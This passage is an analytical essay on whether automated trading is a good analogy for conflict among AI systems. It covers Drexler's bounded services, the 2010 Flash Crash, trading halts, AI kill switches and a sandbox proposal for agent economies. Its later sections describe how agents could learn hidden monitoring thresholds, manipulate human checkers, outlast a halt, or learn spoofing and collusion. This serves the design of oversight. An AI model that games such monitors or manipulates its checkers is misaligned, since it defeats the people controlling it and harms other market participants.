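# Limits of financial markets as an analogy for open-ended conflict among AI systems

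## The argument from trading and how to test it

In automated trading, computer programs buy and sell shares, currencies and other financial instruments, choosing the timing, price and size of each order. Trading firms have run such programs against one another for decades, for large sums and too fast for a person to step in between orders. This is the longest-running example of machines competing against machines for high stakes, so it often comes up in arguments about advanced AI. Some people cite it as proof that narrow programs under human direction are good enough to compete. Others see it as a warning of disaster at machine speed, usually with the crash of 6 May 2010 in mind, when US share prices collapsed and recovered within one afternoon.

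Both uses rest on a dispute about whether winning against a capable opponent takes an autonomous goal-directed agent or a bounded AI system. An autonomous goal-directed agent pursues a broad goal over time and chooses its own means and intermediate aims. A bounded AI system works on a limited task, with limited resources and a limited set of permitted actions, and people set its goals. For example, a program that tries to buy 50,000 shares by the close of trading without pushing up the price is a bounded system, while a program with a bank account and an instruction to make money however it can would be an autonomous agent.

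If bounded systems can compete with autonomous agents, a company or an army that refuses to build such agents gives up little, and rules against them have a fair chance of lasting. If bounded systems can't compete, whoever refuses will lose to someone who doesn't. People who cite trading as evidence that bounded systems can compete mostly care about open-ended conflict, in which competitors can invent new moves, change the rules or change what is at stake. A stock exchange is an unusual kind of contest, so whether the evidence applies to open-ended conflict depends on why bounded systems do well on an exchange.

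### Drexler's argument

The standard case for bounded systems is Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a technical report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. Drexler wrote it to rebut the view that the pursuit of useful AI must end in artificial general intelligence (AGI), which people then usually pictured as a single agent that improves itself and gains great power over the world. He addressed two reasons for holding this view. The first was that self-improving AI would almost unavoidably produce such agents. Drexler replied that many specialised tools could automate AI research piece by piece, without any system rewriting itself.

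The second reason was that agents would be too valuable to resist. Drexler replied that people value AI for the services it performs, which range from driving a car to proving a theorem to "disarming an opponent", and that no single service needs every competence. Someone who wants a new service needs a way to develop it, and development can itself be a set of services. He called this arrangement comprehensive AI services. He thought scientific curiosity might still lead people to build open-ended, self-directed agents, but that military and economic competition "do not in themselves call for such agents". He also expected services to be easier to check, since engineers can test components separately and have independent systems criticise one another's proposals.

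This is a fairly modest claim about incentives. Drexler expected that people would probably build AGI agents anyway unless someone actively prevented it, because so many people want to. He also saw no clear line between a safe service and an unsafe agent.

In his chapter on competition, Drexler asks which decisions people would hand over to machines under pressure. He distinguishes tactical decisions, which are fast choices of action within a plan, from strategic decisions, which are slower choices of the plan, its aims and its limits. He classes financial trading, like missile guidance, as a tactical task. In both, a machine that responds faster than a person has a decisive advantage, and a competitor who insists on human control of each action will take losses. Drexler therefore grants that competition pushes people to hand tactical decisions to machines.

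He thought strategy was different from trading because the stakes are higher, the urgency is lower and the criteria are often ambiguous. His central argument was that a system able to make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, so leaders can benefit from its judgement and still make the choice themselves. The system doesn't need to determine which outcome is best. It can set out the drawbacks, benefits and risks of several plans, discard any plan that is worse than another on every count, and leave the trade-offs to people.

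Drexler had several answers to the obvious worry about delay. A strategy developed slowly can include fast responses. American planners revised US nuclear strategy over decades, for example, and it provides for an overwhelming counterstrike at short notice. Leaders can approve plans that allow great flexibility in an emergency. Surprises that require a wholly new strategy faster than a person can think should be rare, especially for a leader who has had superb advice beforehand. If one does come, the leader can scan a menu of good options and make "a quick, gut choice".

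That last answer concedes more than Drexler seemed to notice, because a person who picks on instinct, in seconds, from options that a machine wrote has something closer to a veto than to control of strategy. The argument is much stronger where the person has time to ask for different options. Drexler also made it conditional, saying that handing over high-level decisions adds risk for little benefit "absent high confidence" that the system will choose as people would want. A long run of good advice could produce that confidence, whether or not it was justified.

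Drexler wrote *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) before the large language models that now dominate the field, but he still holds the same position. His later essay *Framework for a Hypercapable World* argues that people can steer superhuman capability through structured workflows, without autonomous agents that pursue their own agendas. The 2019 argument mentions trading in only a few words, as an example of a task that machines should be expected to take over, but later writers have used the example to support more than that.

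### The case for wider delegation

Critics of Drexler's report used the same example against him, pointing out that in high-speed share trading, waiting for a person costs enough to favour an agent. Programs there already seek profit faster than anyone can effectively supervise. A menu of services may suit a firm that makes things, but someone who only wants a larger bank balance has every reason to hand over the whole task, with as little supervision as possible. Drexler partly anticipated this. He named "money-maximizers" as an example of agents with open-ended goals that people might well build, and said that they posed particularly difficult problems.

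A firm can also hand over strategy gradually. It might let its program choose when to send orders, then how large a position to hold, then which markets to enter. Each step removes a delay and looks sensible once a rival has taken it. Drexler expected senior people to keep their authority unless someone more powerful forced them out. That is a weak safeguard in a competitive industry, because shareholders do force out managers who lose money.

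In *Agents of change*, a speech for the Bank of England, Breeden (2026) said that AI agents may soon devise trading strategies as well as carry them out, and that firms are unlikely to be able to keep a person in the loop for every action. Drexler reserves the devising of strategies for people, though a firm could still ask its agents for several strategies and choose among them.

Another objection is that military goals are harder to specify than trading goals. A trading firm can express most of what it wants by telling its program to increase the value of a portfolio within a loss limit. An order to hold a town leaves open how many soldiers the town is worth, what to do about the civilians in it, and whether holding it still makes sense once the enemy has gone around it. The economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay have made a related point about how war differs from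 commerce.

The difficulty of stating the goal doesn't clearly help either side. If nobody can write the goal down, that is a good reason to keep a person in charge, and Drexler gave ambiguous criteria as a reason strategy would stay with people. But it also undermines the bounded system, which needs somebody to give it a clear task. Commanders under pressure will probably settle for a proxy, something countable that roughly tracks success, and will delegate more to a system that does well on it. The critics expected this of military AI in particular, because reasonable proxies exist and the incentive to get ahead of the other side is strong. So difficulty in stating the goal slows delegation only while people refuse to accept a proxy.

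### What happens to an order

Both sides discuss trading as if everyone knew what a trading program does. The details are worth describing because a single order shows most of what makes markets special.

When a firm wants to buy 500 shares of a company on a US stock exchange, its program sends a message with a few fields: the company's ticker symbol, whether to buy or sell, the number of shares, the highest price the firm will pay (say $20.03), and how long the order should stay open. The program can later amend or cancel the order, but it can communicate little else to the exchange.

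Before the order goes in, the firm's broker has to check it automatically under a rule that the US Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in 2010. The broker must block orders that would take the customer over a credit limit, or whose price or size looks like a mistake. The exchange also checks that the symbol exists, that the price falls on a permitted step, and that trading in that share is open, and it immediately returns any order that fails.

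An order that passes goes to the matching engine, the program that pairs buyers with sellers. The exchange lists every order still waiting in an order book. Suppose the book shows 300 shares on offer at $20.02 and another 400 at $20.03. The engine fills the buyer's order with the cheapest shares first and, at the same price, takes the earliest sell order first. The firm gets 300 shares at $20.02 and 200 at $20.03, and pays $10,012. If nobody had offered shares at $20.03 or less, the order would have joined the book and waited.

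Settlement comes next. A clearing house stands between the buyer and the seller and guarantees the trade to each, so neither has to trust the other or even know who it is. The shares and the cash change hands on the next business day.

Four features of markets show up in this example:

- Fixed rules. Every competitor knows in advance how the engine ranks orders, and none of them can alter the ranking while they play. Exchanges do amend their rules, but slowly and in public.
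- A narrow action space. The action space is the set of moves open to a competitor at any moment. Here the moves are to send, amend or cancel an order, or to do nothing.
- An outside referee, which is a body with power over all competitors that can halt play, punish or undo results. The exchange can stop trading in a share and cancel trades at plainly mistaken prices. The regulator can fine a firm or bar it from the market.
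- Measurable payoffs. A payoff is measurable if competitors can count the result soon, often and in one agreed unit. If the firm sells its 500 shares a minute later at $20.05, it has made $13 before fees, and its program can try again thousands of times that day.

These features belong to the exchange, but trading firms also compete outside it. They build faster communication lines, hire away each other's staff, and lobby regulators over the rules that bind their programs. This wider contest is far more open-ended, and people run it. Automated trading programs have therefore been shown to work only in the part of the competition that people had bounded for them.

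### Five lessons and Hesse's test

People draw five lessons from this record:

1. Bounded systems with human-set strategy can compete successfully.
2. Speed hands tactics to machines and leaves strategy to people.
3. Systems that each work as designed can fail together.
4. Halts and limits imposed from outside can contain such failures.
5. A narrow goal and few permitted actions do not rule out harmful strategies.

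The first two are roughly Drexler's, and the rest come from problems in markets and attempts to fix them. All five could be true of trading but useless elsewhere. Cyber attacks and share prices both move fast, but that alone is no reason to expect measures that calm a stock exchange to work in a cyber conflict.

In *Models and Analogies in Science* (1963), the philosopher of science Mary Hesse divided such comparisons into three parts, using the example of a physicist picturing a gas as a crowd of billiard balls. The positive analogy covers the properties of the balls that gas molecules share, such as motion and impact, and the negative analogy covers those they plainly lack, such as colour. The neutral analogy covers the properties not yet known to belong to either group. This third part makes a model useful because it gives scientists something to check.

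As well as resemblances, Hesse required a causal connection, within the familiar case, between the shared properties and the property to be inferred. If an essential part of that connection falls in the negative analogy, the inference fails, however alike the two cases look otherwise.

A lesson from trading transfers to a new setting only if the mechanism that produced it is also present there. If a necessary part of the mechanism is missing, the lesson may still be true, but showing that requires evidence from the new setting. If nobody knows whether the part is present, the lesson is a hypothesis. Applying this test requires saying what the mechanisms are, which people who cite trading usually don't do.

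### The mechanism behind each lesson

Bounded systems compete well in markets largely because the task suits them. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) looked at firms that trade with their own money and at hedge funds that follow systematic rules. These firms use models ranging from simple statistics to neural networks, which work best when they have a clear goal, such as predicting a price, and plenty of good historical data. Markets for shares, currencies and exchange-traded derivatives provide both. No technique, old or new, generally beat the others. Neural networks could behave unexpectedly where data were scarce or conditions differed from those in training. The success of bounded systems in trading therefore depends on a goal that people can state in advance, enough repetition for a system to learn from, and reasonably stable conditions.

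As of late 2026, trading firms still make little use of autonomous agents for actual trading. *AI Adoption Accelerates in Capital Markets, but Autonomy Remains Limited* (Lyudvig, November 2026) reported that nearly half of surveyed firms had generative AI in production. In *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026), traders said that rogue-agent risks and the value of human relationships would protect their jobs for a while. Breeden said in June that firms mostly kept autonomous AI to lower-risk work such as research, and warned that this could change quickly. A survey by the consultancy Mercer of 131 asset managers, which move more slowly than high-frequency traders, found that only 5% used AI for autonomous or semi-autonomous decisions on recommendations or trades (*Most asset managers are using AI*, InvestmentNews, 2026).

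Some of this restraint probably supports Drexler's argument, but the reasons firms give complicate that reading. In the same survey, 69% cited problems with data and 59% cited regulatory or compliance concerns. The Bank of England likewise noted that an autonomous model might ignore the rules against market abuse, leaving human managers to deal with the consequences. Regulation is thus part of what keeps autonomous agents out of the market. Bounded trading systems have mostly been beating other bounded systems, in a market that penalises autonomous ones, so the trading record can't show how they would perform against capable autonomous agents with no regulator watching.

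The division between machine tactics and human strategy depends partly on a difference in timescales. Computers match orders in millionths of a second, while a firm's choice of markets, capital and loss limits can stand for weeks. The division also depends on the firm's freedom to stop. A trading firm that no longer understands what is happening can cancel its orders and leave the market. It gives up some profit and may be left with shares it doesn't want, but its rivals cannot then take the rest of its capital. That freedom gives people time to think about strategy, and an army under attack doesn't have it. The fear of a flash war, an escalation between automated military systems that moves too fast for humans to intervene, is essentially a fear that rapid tactical exchanges will settle the strategic question before anyone has considered it.

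Joint failure comes from feedback through a shared signal. Every program reads the price, and every program's orders move it. One firm can sensibly limit its losses with a rule that sells when the price has dropped by some amount. If many firms have similar rules, the first sales push the price down to where the next rule fires, and so on, even though no single program is faulty. The Bank of England said that the collective behaviour of firms can threaten stability even when each firm manages its own risks well, and expected more advanced AI strategies to increase this threat if they led firms into similar positions. Breeden described experiments with the Bank for International Settlements' Innovation Hub and Germany's Bundesbank that use simulation to find out which features of an agent's design lead to herding. The mechanism doesn't require money, only systems that react quickly to one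 another through shared signals.

Halts are more demanding. A circuit breaker is a rule that automatically pauses activity when prices, or some other measure, cross a set threshold. It works on an exchange because every order has to pass through the same system, so the exchange can stop trading by no longer accepting or matching orders. The exchange also has legal authority to stop all its members at once, so no firm can use the pause to trade against the others there. Firms can try to trade elsewhere, which is why a halt needs to cover every venue. Breeden asked whether markets with AI agents would need similar guardrails to limit or stop trading across the whole market if faulty models caused a meltdown. In a new setting, a halt would likewise need a point that all activity passes through and somebody with authority to close it to all sides at once. A kill switch that shuts down only a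 competitor's own systems is useful, but it leaves the opponent's systems running.

The lesson about harmful strategies conflicts with Drexler's argument that strongly optimising a system for a bounded task constrains it more tightly, because any effort spent off the task is waste. He wrote that well-optimised components would have "no spare time to daydream about world domination". That seems right about distractions, but the pressure to avoid waste doesn't prevent harm that helps with the task. In spoofing, for example, a trader places large orders intending to cancel them, so that other traders see demand that isn't there and move their prices. Each message the trader sends is valid in form, and the harm comes from the sequence and its effect on everyone else. Algorithmic collusion is another example, in which pricing or trading programs keep profits above the competitive level without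 an agreement between their owners.

The mechanism is a search for whatever scores well, using a score that leaves out harm to others. A narrow action space limits the choices for each move, but programs make thousands of moves in a row, so even three kinds of message allow an enormous number of possible sequences. The same search has more strategies to find in a setting with more kinds of move and a rougher measure of success than profit.

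## The Flash Crash of 2010 and the trading halts that followed

The crash of 6 May 2010 is the best-documented case of trading programs failing together. The worst of the selling began in one futures contract on one exchange, so investigators could trace every purchase and sale to an account. The usual starting point for studying it is the joint report that staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US futures regulator, published that September.

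The contract was the E-mini, a bet on the level of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. One E-mini was worth about $55,000 that afternoon. Investors who own a lot of shares often sell E-minis when they are nervous, because doing so is quicker and cheaper than selling the shares.

### Thirty-six minutes

Prices had been falling all day on fears about Greek government debt, and fewer people than usual were willing to buy. At 2:32 p.m. in New York, an asset manager started a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it held. The joint report did not name the seller, but Daly identified it as Waddell & Reed in *The Telltale Trade*.

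The program was set to sell contracts at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, with no price limit or minimum duration. Earlier in the year, the same firm had taken more than five hours to sell a similar amount, using a mix of human traders and programs that accounted for price, time and volume.

High-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade many times a second and rarely hold anything for long, bought many of the first contracts. So did arbitrageurs, who sold the matching shares at the same time, which spread the selling to the stock market. Around 2:41 the high-frequency traders began selling what they had bought, largely to one another. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27 they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half the market's volume, but added only about 200 to their holdings. The joint report compared this to a game of hot potato. By then the price had dropped more than 5%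 in under five minutes. The buy orders left in the book totaled fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the level at the start of the day.

At 2:45:28 the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. The exchange's matching engine does this automatically when a chain of stop orders (orders to sell once the price falls to a chosen level) would push the price outside a set range. During the pause traders could still send, change and cancel orders, but the engine matched none of them. Trading then restarted with an auction like the one that opens each day. The price steadied and soon began to climb.

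Many individual stocks kept falling. Trading firms had set their systems to stop when prices moved oddly, so that someone could check the data. During these checks, hardly anyone was buying. Orders to sell at any price were then filled at placeholder bids, some as low as a cent, which dealers had posted only because the rules required them to quote something. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 stocks and funds were made at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. By 3:08 the E-mini was nearly back to its level before the drop.

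The exchanges then agreed to cancel trades made at prices 60% or more away from the earlier price. They chose that threshold after the crash, and someone who had sold at 59% below the earlier price kept the loss. A trader who had bought at 61% below and quickly resold at a normal price could have the purchase cancelled but not the sale, and so owe shares they didn't have. Trading firms told the regulators that uncertainty about which trades would be cancelled made them less willing to buy in a falling market.

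### How the selling fed itself

*The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, draws on the exchange's record of every E-mini trade that week. On the three days before the crash, the market traded about 2.4 million contracts in each 405-minute session, or roughly 5,900 a minute. A program selling 9% of that volume would sell about 530 contracts a minute and take about two hours and twenty minutes to sell 75,000.

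If fast traders start passing the same contracts around and volume triples, the program also triples its selling, to about 1,600 contracts a minute, even though no new investor has arrived who wants to keep them. Kyle (2014), in *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash*, described this loop in a lecture, explaining that reselling raises volume and higher volume speeds up the program. On the day of the crash, the program sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes, or 2,700 a minute, five times the pace that ordinary volume would have produced. Some of the extra volume came from other frightened investors rather than from reselling.

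The program's own sales can also drive the loop. If fast traders resell each contract *n* times before it reaches someone who keeps it, one contract sold adds 1 + *n* trades to that minute's volume. The program responds by selling 0.09 × (1 + *n*) more contracts in the next minute. With two resales that is 0.27, so the effect dies away quickly. With ten resales it is 0.99, and with eleven it is 1.08, so the sales grow every minute until the order runs out.

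This arithmetic simplifies the real market, where resales spread over more than one minute and stopped when traders became frightened. But it shows why a limit of 9% of volume, which sounds cautious, gave so little protection. Whoever chose it was using volume to measure how much the market could absorb. Volume stopped measuring that once traders were reselling the same contracts to each other, a loop that a price limit would have broken.

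### The dispute over causes

The loop depends on fast traders. To test whether they were to blame for the crash, Kirilenko and colleagues sorted more than 15,000 accounts by how they traded, and found 16 extremely active ones that bought and sold all day and held little. In the three days before the crash, changes in these accounts' holdings had a regular statistical relation to second-by-second changes in price. That relation stayed the same as prices collapsed, though it changed for slower intermediaries. The fast traders also lacked the capacity to absorb the sale, since their combined holdings never went much above 4,000 contracts on any of the four days.

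This does not clear the fast traders of blame, though people sometimes read it that way. Their accounts tended to buy as the price rose and sell as it fell. Shortly before the pause, they sold about 2,000 contracts aggressively while the price dropped sharply. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues, 2010), an earlier version of the same study, concluded that fast traders had not set off the crash but appeared to have made it worse. The two versions are compatible because a program can follow its usual rule and still do damage when conditions around it have changed, which is how systems that each work as designed can fail together.

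The large sale is also hard to blame for the crash. If the program had sold 35,000 contracts by 2:45, it sold the other 40,000 while the price was recovering, so selling on that scale evidently didn't crash the market once buyers had returned. Kirilenko and colleagues list several rival explanations. Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara found abnormal order flow in the hours before the crash. Menkveld and Yueshen argued that the trading that normally keeps the E-mini in line with a fund tracking the same index may have broken down.

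In 2015 US authorities accused Navinder Sarao, who traded E-minis from his parents' house in west London, of contributing to the crash by spoofing. His program kept several large sell orders a few price steps above the market and moved them whenever the price moved, so other traders could see the orders but could rarely trade with them. At times on 6 May they made up a fifth or more of all the sell orders in the book. Sarao pleaded guilty in 2016 to spoofing and wire fraud, and in 2020 a judge in Chicago sentenced him to time served and a year's home confinement.

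Sarao's guilty plea establishes that he spoofed, but not how much his orders contributed to the crash. By the authorities' own account, he switched the program off at about 2:40, just before the steepest part of the fall, and he had used similar methods on many days when nothing crashed. His orders may well have made the market more fragile when traders were already nervous. The trader data can't show how much they mattered, because Kirilenko and colleagues had records only of completed trades, and spoofers intend to cancel their orders before they are filled.

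Probably no single cause was sufficient, but the CME's pause didn't depend on a diagnosis. The engine stopped because the price was about to leave its range, and it would have done so whether the cause was a mutual fund, a spoofer or a software fault. One recovery doesn't prove that the pause caused it, but it is consistent with the idea that buyers existed and needed a few seconds to act.

### What regulators changed

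The safeguards introduced since 2010 act at different stages of an order, starting with brokers' automatic checks for mistakes and insufficient credit. Similar checks would probably have let the 2010 sale through, because the seller intended to sell 75,000 contracts and could afford to. Checks can also fail. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $400 million in about 45 minutes when faulty software sent millions of unintended orders.

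Within weeks of the crash, the SEC told Congress that it was working with the exchanges on a way to pause trading in individual shares after large price moves. The first version stopped trading in a share for five minutes if its price had moved 10% in the previous five. A scheme called Limit Up-Limit Down replaced it from 2013. For large companies, it generally forbids trades more than 5% above or below the average price of the last five minutes. If a share's price stays at the edge of that band for 15 seconds, every US exchange pauses trading in it for at least five minutes. The band is arguably more useful than the pause because it blocks a sale at one cent, so nobody has to cancel it that evening.

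Halts for the whole stock market had existed since the crash of 1987, but the Flash Crash did not trigger one because the Dow Jones index fell a little over 9% at worst and the first threshold was 10%. Regulators later switched to the S&P 500 and lowered the threshold. Except late in the day, a fall of 7% or 13% from the previous day's close now stops all US share trading for 15 minutes. A fall of 20% at any time closes the market for the rest of the day. The exchanges also specified in advance how far a trade's price must be from a reference price before they will cancel the trade.

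### How the halts have performed

The market-wide halt worked as intended in March 2020, when the start of the pandemic triggered it on four days. Trading resumed after 15 minutes each time, and the index never reached the 13% threshold. A working group of exchanges and trading firms later judged that the halts had helped calm the market. The episode is decent evidence that such halts are safe to use, but weaker evidence that they help, because nobody knows how prices would have moved without them.

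Pausing shares one at a time disrupted trading on 24 August 2015. US shares opened sharply lower after Asian markets fell overnight, and the exchanges paused 471 different shares and funds a total of 1,278 times. Traders keep the price of a share fund in line by comparing it with the prices of the shares it holds. Each pause followed the rules, but with some of those shares paused and others trading, traders couldn't work out what the funds were worth and stopped buying them. One large fund that tracks the S&P 500 briefly traded about 26% down, while the index had fallen by roughly 5%.

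China's experience was worse. On 4 January 2016 the country introduced a rule that stopped share trading for 15 minutes when an index of large companies fell 5%, and for the rest of the day when it fell 7%. The market hit both thresholds that day. On 7 January it hit both again, this time within half an hour of opening, falling from the first to the second in a couple of minutes of trading. The regulator suspended the rule that night.

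Economists call this the magnet effect. If the market may be about to close, an investor who might need to sell later today has a reason to sell now, and so does everyone else. Chen, Petukhov, Wang and Xing modelled this in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* and found that prices became more volatile as a halt approached, and that the halt itself became more likely. The American working group found little sign of such a rush in 2020. The design of the halts may explain the difference. China's two thresholds were only two percentage points apart, so after the first halt traders could see that the market was about to close for the day, while the first two American thresholds are six points apart. Falls of 5% were also fairly common in China at the time. A halt seems to do most harm when traders expect it and can't risk being unable to sell while it lasts.

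The London Metal Exchange (LME) has cancelled trades as well as halting them. In the early hours of 8 March 2022, the price of nickel roughly doubled to more than $100,000 a tonne as firms that had bet on a fall rushed to buy nickel to close their positions. The exchange's overnight staff had switched off the price bands that would have slowed the rise. That morning the LME suspended trading and cancelled every nickel trade made since midnight, worth about $12 billion. It said that its members would otherwise have had to put up almost $20 billion in extra collateral, and that several of them would have gone bankrupt.

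Buyers and sellers had agreed genuine trades at prices they had chosen, with no mistyped orders, and the LME cancelled them because it judged the consequences intolerable. Two trading firms that had lost their profits sued, and the English courts sided with the exchange, whose rulebook gave it the power to cancel the trades. The rules are therefore fixed for traders, but the operator can set aside a result that it thinks would break the market. In this case, that helped those whose losing bets were large enough to threaten everyone else. The decision may have been right at the time, but it also gives the next trader with an enormous losing position reason to think the exchange might rescue them.

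### Kill switches for AI traders

The Bank of England has begun to ask whether markets with AI agents need more than trading halts. In April 2026, it rejected a parliamentary committee's complaint that it was taking a wait-and-see approach and pointed to its simulations of AI risks, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026).

In her June speech, Breeden said the question was broadening from whether firms use models well to whether the financial system can observe and contain what the models do. She asked about market-wide kill switches as one possible remedy for simulations to explore, alongside building public policy aims into the agents' own objectives. She announced no rule, though Seers (2026), reporting the speech, listed kill switches among measures under consideration, which sounds closer to a plan than anything Breeden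 said.

A kill switch for faulty AI would also need to identify AI traders, which is hard because an order to sell 500 shares looks much the same whether a person or an AI chose it. British and European rules require firms to record which algorithm was responsible for an order, which would help if the records were accurate and someone could act on them in time. An ordinary circuit breaker avoids the problem by stopping everyone, but that also shuts out potential buyers.

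Existing trading halts may also be poorly suited to AI agents. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, tested how three language models traded a single position, then filled a simulated market with hundreds of agents that decided the same way. One fake headline crashed the market in every run with 400 agents, because each agent sold its entire position in one order and all the orders arrived within a single decision cycle. Limit Up-Limit Down didn't trigger a pause in any of the 300 headline runs. An automatic freeze that didn't wait for a language model prevented the damage, as did hard loss limits outside the model. None of the 15 published agent designs they reviewed described such a freeze.

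These simulations are harsher than real markets, where investors differ in what they hold and large firms usually split up their orders. They are still a reason to test a halt against crashes that new traders might cause, not only those that older traders caused. They are also a reason to put the halt outside the agent, because an agent that has to reason its way to stopping will stop late and may be reasoning from the same fake headline that started the trouble.

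### What a halt needs

These cases suggest five conditions for a working halt:

1. Authority over every participant. The CME could stop the E-mini because all trading in it took place there. On the same afternoon the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in some shares, and orders went to other exchanges that hadn't. Armies have no exchange above them at all.
2. A shared trigger signal. Some measure has to show that things are going wrong, and participants have to accept it as the reason to stop. A price does this well because it is public, changes constantly and is hard to argue with.
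3. A simultaneous stop. Related activity has to stop together, or what is still running will lose its bearings, as the funds did in 2015. Even the successful pause in 2010 had this flaw. The Institute for Financial Markets, or IFM, pointed out that stopping the E-mini would have cut the link between futures and shares for those five seconds.
4. No lasting advantage from the stop. If competitors can gain by carrying on while others wait, nobody will want to stop. If they can gain by causing a halt, someone will cause one. Short pauses on exchanges mostly avoid both problems, because every trader comes back to the same order book with the same holdings. The nickel cancellation didn't avoid them.
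5. Losses that people can limit or undo. A halt only prevents further damage. Exchanges can also reverse some of what has already happened, because they have a complete record of the trades and the shares usually haven't moved yet.

The first and fourth conditions depend on each other. Competitors who don't trust one another can accept a pause if someone can enforce it on all of them, because then nobody loses their position by waiting. Without that authority, each has to decide alone whether to stop, and stopping alone is usually a bad idea, however well the trigger is designed.

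Even a halt that meets all five conditions deals only with sudden trouble. It would not stop collusion among trading programs, for instance, which can keep prices steadily too high without crossing a threshold.

### Circuit breakers for economies of AI agents

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind proposal, applies the idea of a circuit breaker to a market that is still largely hypothetical. It argues that general intelligence might first appear in a network of specialised agents that pass tasks to one another, with no single agent able to do everything. It cites Drexler's services as a forerunner. Its main safeguard is a sandbox, a controlled online market where such agents would do business, with monitored links to the outside world.

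The circuit breakers would monitor for warning signs such as a jump in transactions between agents, one group of agents taking an unusual share of resources, or a burst of newly made tools. The system would respond in tiers. It could raise the cost of transactions or limit how often particular agents can act, and at the extreme it could pause all non-essential activity. It would then send the problem for analysis, and full activity would resume once someone had classified the anomaly and, if necessary, contained it.

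The proposal handles authority well, because whoever runs the sandbox owns the venue. The operator can refuse entry to any agent without a verified identity tied to a legal owner, and can require agents to accept the halt as a condition of taking part. An agent economy could therefore start with an advantage over the US stock market, where regulators had to coordinate a dozen or so exchanges after the fact. *Fundamental Market Design as a Layer of AI-Agent Alignment* (Inverso, Tuosto and Žunić, 2026) gives a reason to use that authority early. Agents may learn whatever a market's rules reward, including delay and manipulation, so the operator can design the market to discourage some bad behaviour before any halt is necessary.

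Choosing the trigger is harder, because an agent economy has no single number that plays the role of the S&P 500. A sudden rise in transactions could be the start of a cascade or ordinary heavy demand, and a burst of new tools might be what customers are paying for. False alarms would be expensive, and operators tend to loosen the threshold after several of them. Tomašev and colleagues also want to hide the details of monitoring from the agents so that the agents can't game it. This might reduce the rush seen in China, since agents can't race to beat a threshold they don't know about. But capable agents could learn roughly where the threshold lies by watching when halts happen, and their owners would find it hard to plan for a stop they can't predict or check.

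To halt all agents at once, someone must first find them all. An agent may have delegated parts of its task to other agents, which may have done the same, and pausing the first one leaves the rest running. Tomašev and colleagues recognise this and call for reliable tracking of delegated processes inside the sandbox. Their exception for essential activity could cause more trouble, because somebody has to decide what counts as essential and every owner will argue that their agent qualifies. An agent that keeps running while its rivals wait can take their customers or computing power, so a generous exception restores the advantage that a halt is supposed to remove. Slowing down particular agents raises the same worry, because a competitor might learn to trigger the alarm that slows a rival.

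Losses inside the sandbox look manageable. The operator could reverse payments, and under the proposal an agent's owner would forfeit a deposit if the agent behaved maliciously or negligently. Outside the sandbox, no operator can recall an email once someone has read it, or private data once someone has copied it. Tomašev and colleagues would have humans check outputs before they affect real systems, but they concede that a highly capable system might overwhelm or manipulate the checkers. They also acknowledge that the market's economic value comes from its effects on the real world. An operator who wants to attract business will therefore be under pressure to open more channels to the outside, and each one makes the fifth condition harder to meet.

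Ownership of the venue also raises the problem seen in the nickel market. The company that runs the sandbox might have its own agents there, or depend on a few large customers for most of its revenue. It would then have a financial stake in deciding whose activity to pause, when to restart and which transactions to reverse. The LME was at least subject to courts and a financial regulator, and in 2025 the regulator fined it £9.2 million over its controls that night. Tomašev and colleagues include outside regulation and independent overseers among their layers of defence. These probably matter more to a trustworthy halt than the choice of threshold, because participants who expect the operator to favour itself have good reason to keep their most valuable agents elsewhere.

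## Trading algorithms that learn to collude

If a few trading programs began competing less hard with one another, they would never trigger a trading halt, but their owners would earn more at the expense of other investors. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) used simulations to test whether programs could learn to do this by trial and error, with no agreement between their owners and no way to communicate. The programs could choose only how much to buy or sell, but they still learned to collude, in two quite different ways.

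### The simulated market

The simulation runs in rounds. Each round has a new asset, much like an option in its last hours, that pays out its true value when the round ends. These values vary around a known average. Four kinds of trader take part:

- Informed traders, two of them in the main experiments, know the true value before they trade. They represent hedge funds and trading firms with good research.
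- Noise traders buy and sell at random, for reasons such as needing cash.
- Investors who ignore news buy more when the price is below the long-run average and sell more when it is above. They include pension funds hedging a risk and amateurs trading on price charts.
- A market maker, a dealer who takes whatever is left over, sees the total of the informed and noise orders but not who sent them. The market maker sets a price that keeps its own holdings small and stays close to the true value.

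An informed trader earns the gap between value and price on each share. Buying pushes the price up, so a larger order lowers the profit per share for both informed traders.

Suppose the asset is worth $12 more than average, and each share that the two informed traders buy raises the price by one cent. If each trader maximises its own profit given what the other is doing, each buys 400 shares. The price rises by $8, which leaves a gain of $4 a share, and each makes $1,600. If the two acted as a single firm, they would buy 300 shares each, the price would rise by $6, and each would make $1,800. But a trader who expects the other to buy 300 does best by buying 450, which earns it $2,025 and cuts the other's profit to $1,350.

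Dou and colleagues measure collusion as the share of the gap between competitive profit and perfect-cartel profit that the traders capture. In this example, the competitive profit of $1,600 scores 0, the cartel profit of $1,800 scores 1, and a profit of $1,750 scores 0.75. They call an outcome collusive if profits are above the competitive level and each trader could gain in the short term, at the others' expense, by deviating.

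### Why a trader would hold back

In a single round, a trader has a strong incentive to cheat. Repetition can change that because the other trader can respond in later rounds. Economists usually explain this with a simple example. Suppose each trader makes 1 per round when both compete, 1.5 when both collude, and 2 in a round when it cheats and the other doesn't. Suppose also that both collude until one cheats, and then both compete forever.

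Let *δ* be the weight a trader puts on the next round's profit compared with this round's. Colluding forever is worth 1.5/(1 − *δ*). Cheating once is worth 2 + *δ*/(1 − *δ*). Colluding is at least as good as cheating when *δ* ≥ (2 − 1.5)/(2 − 1) = 0.5, meaning that next round's profit counts at least half as much as this round's. The same calculation for the dollar example gives a threshold of about 0.53. The programs in the main experiments used a weight of 0.95.

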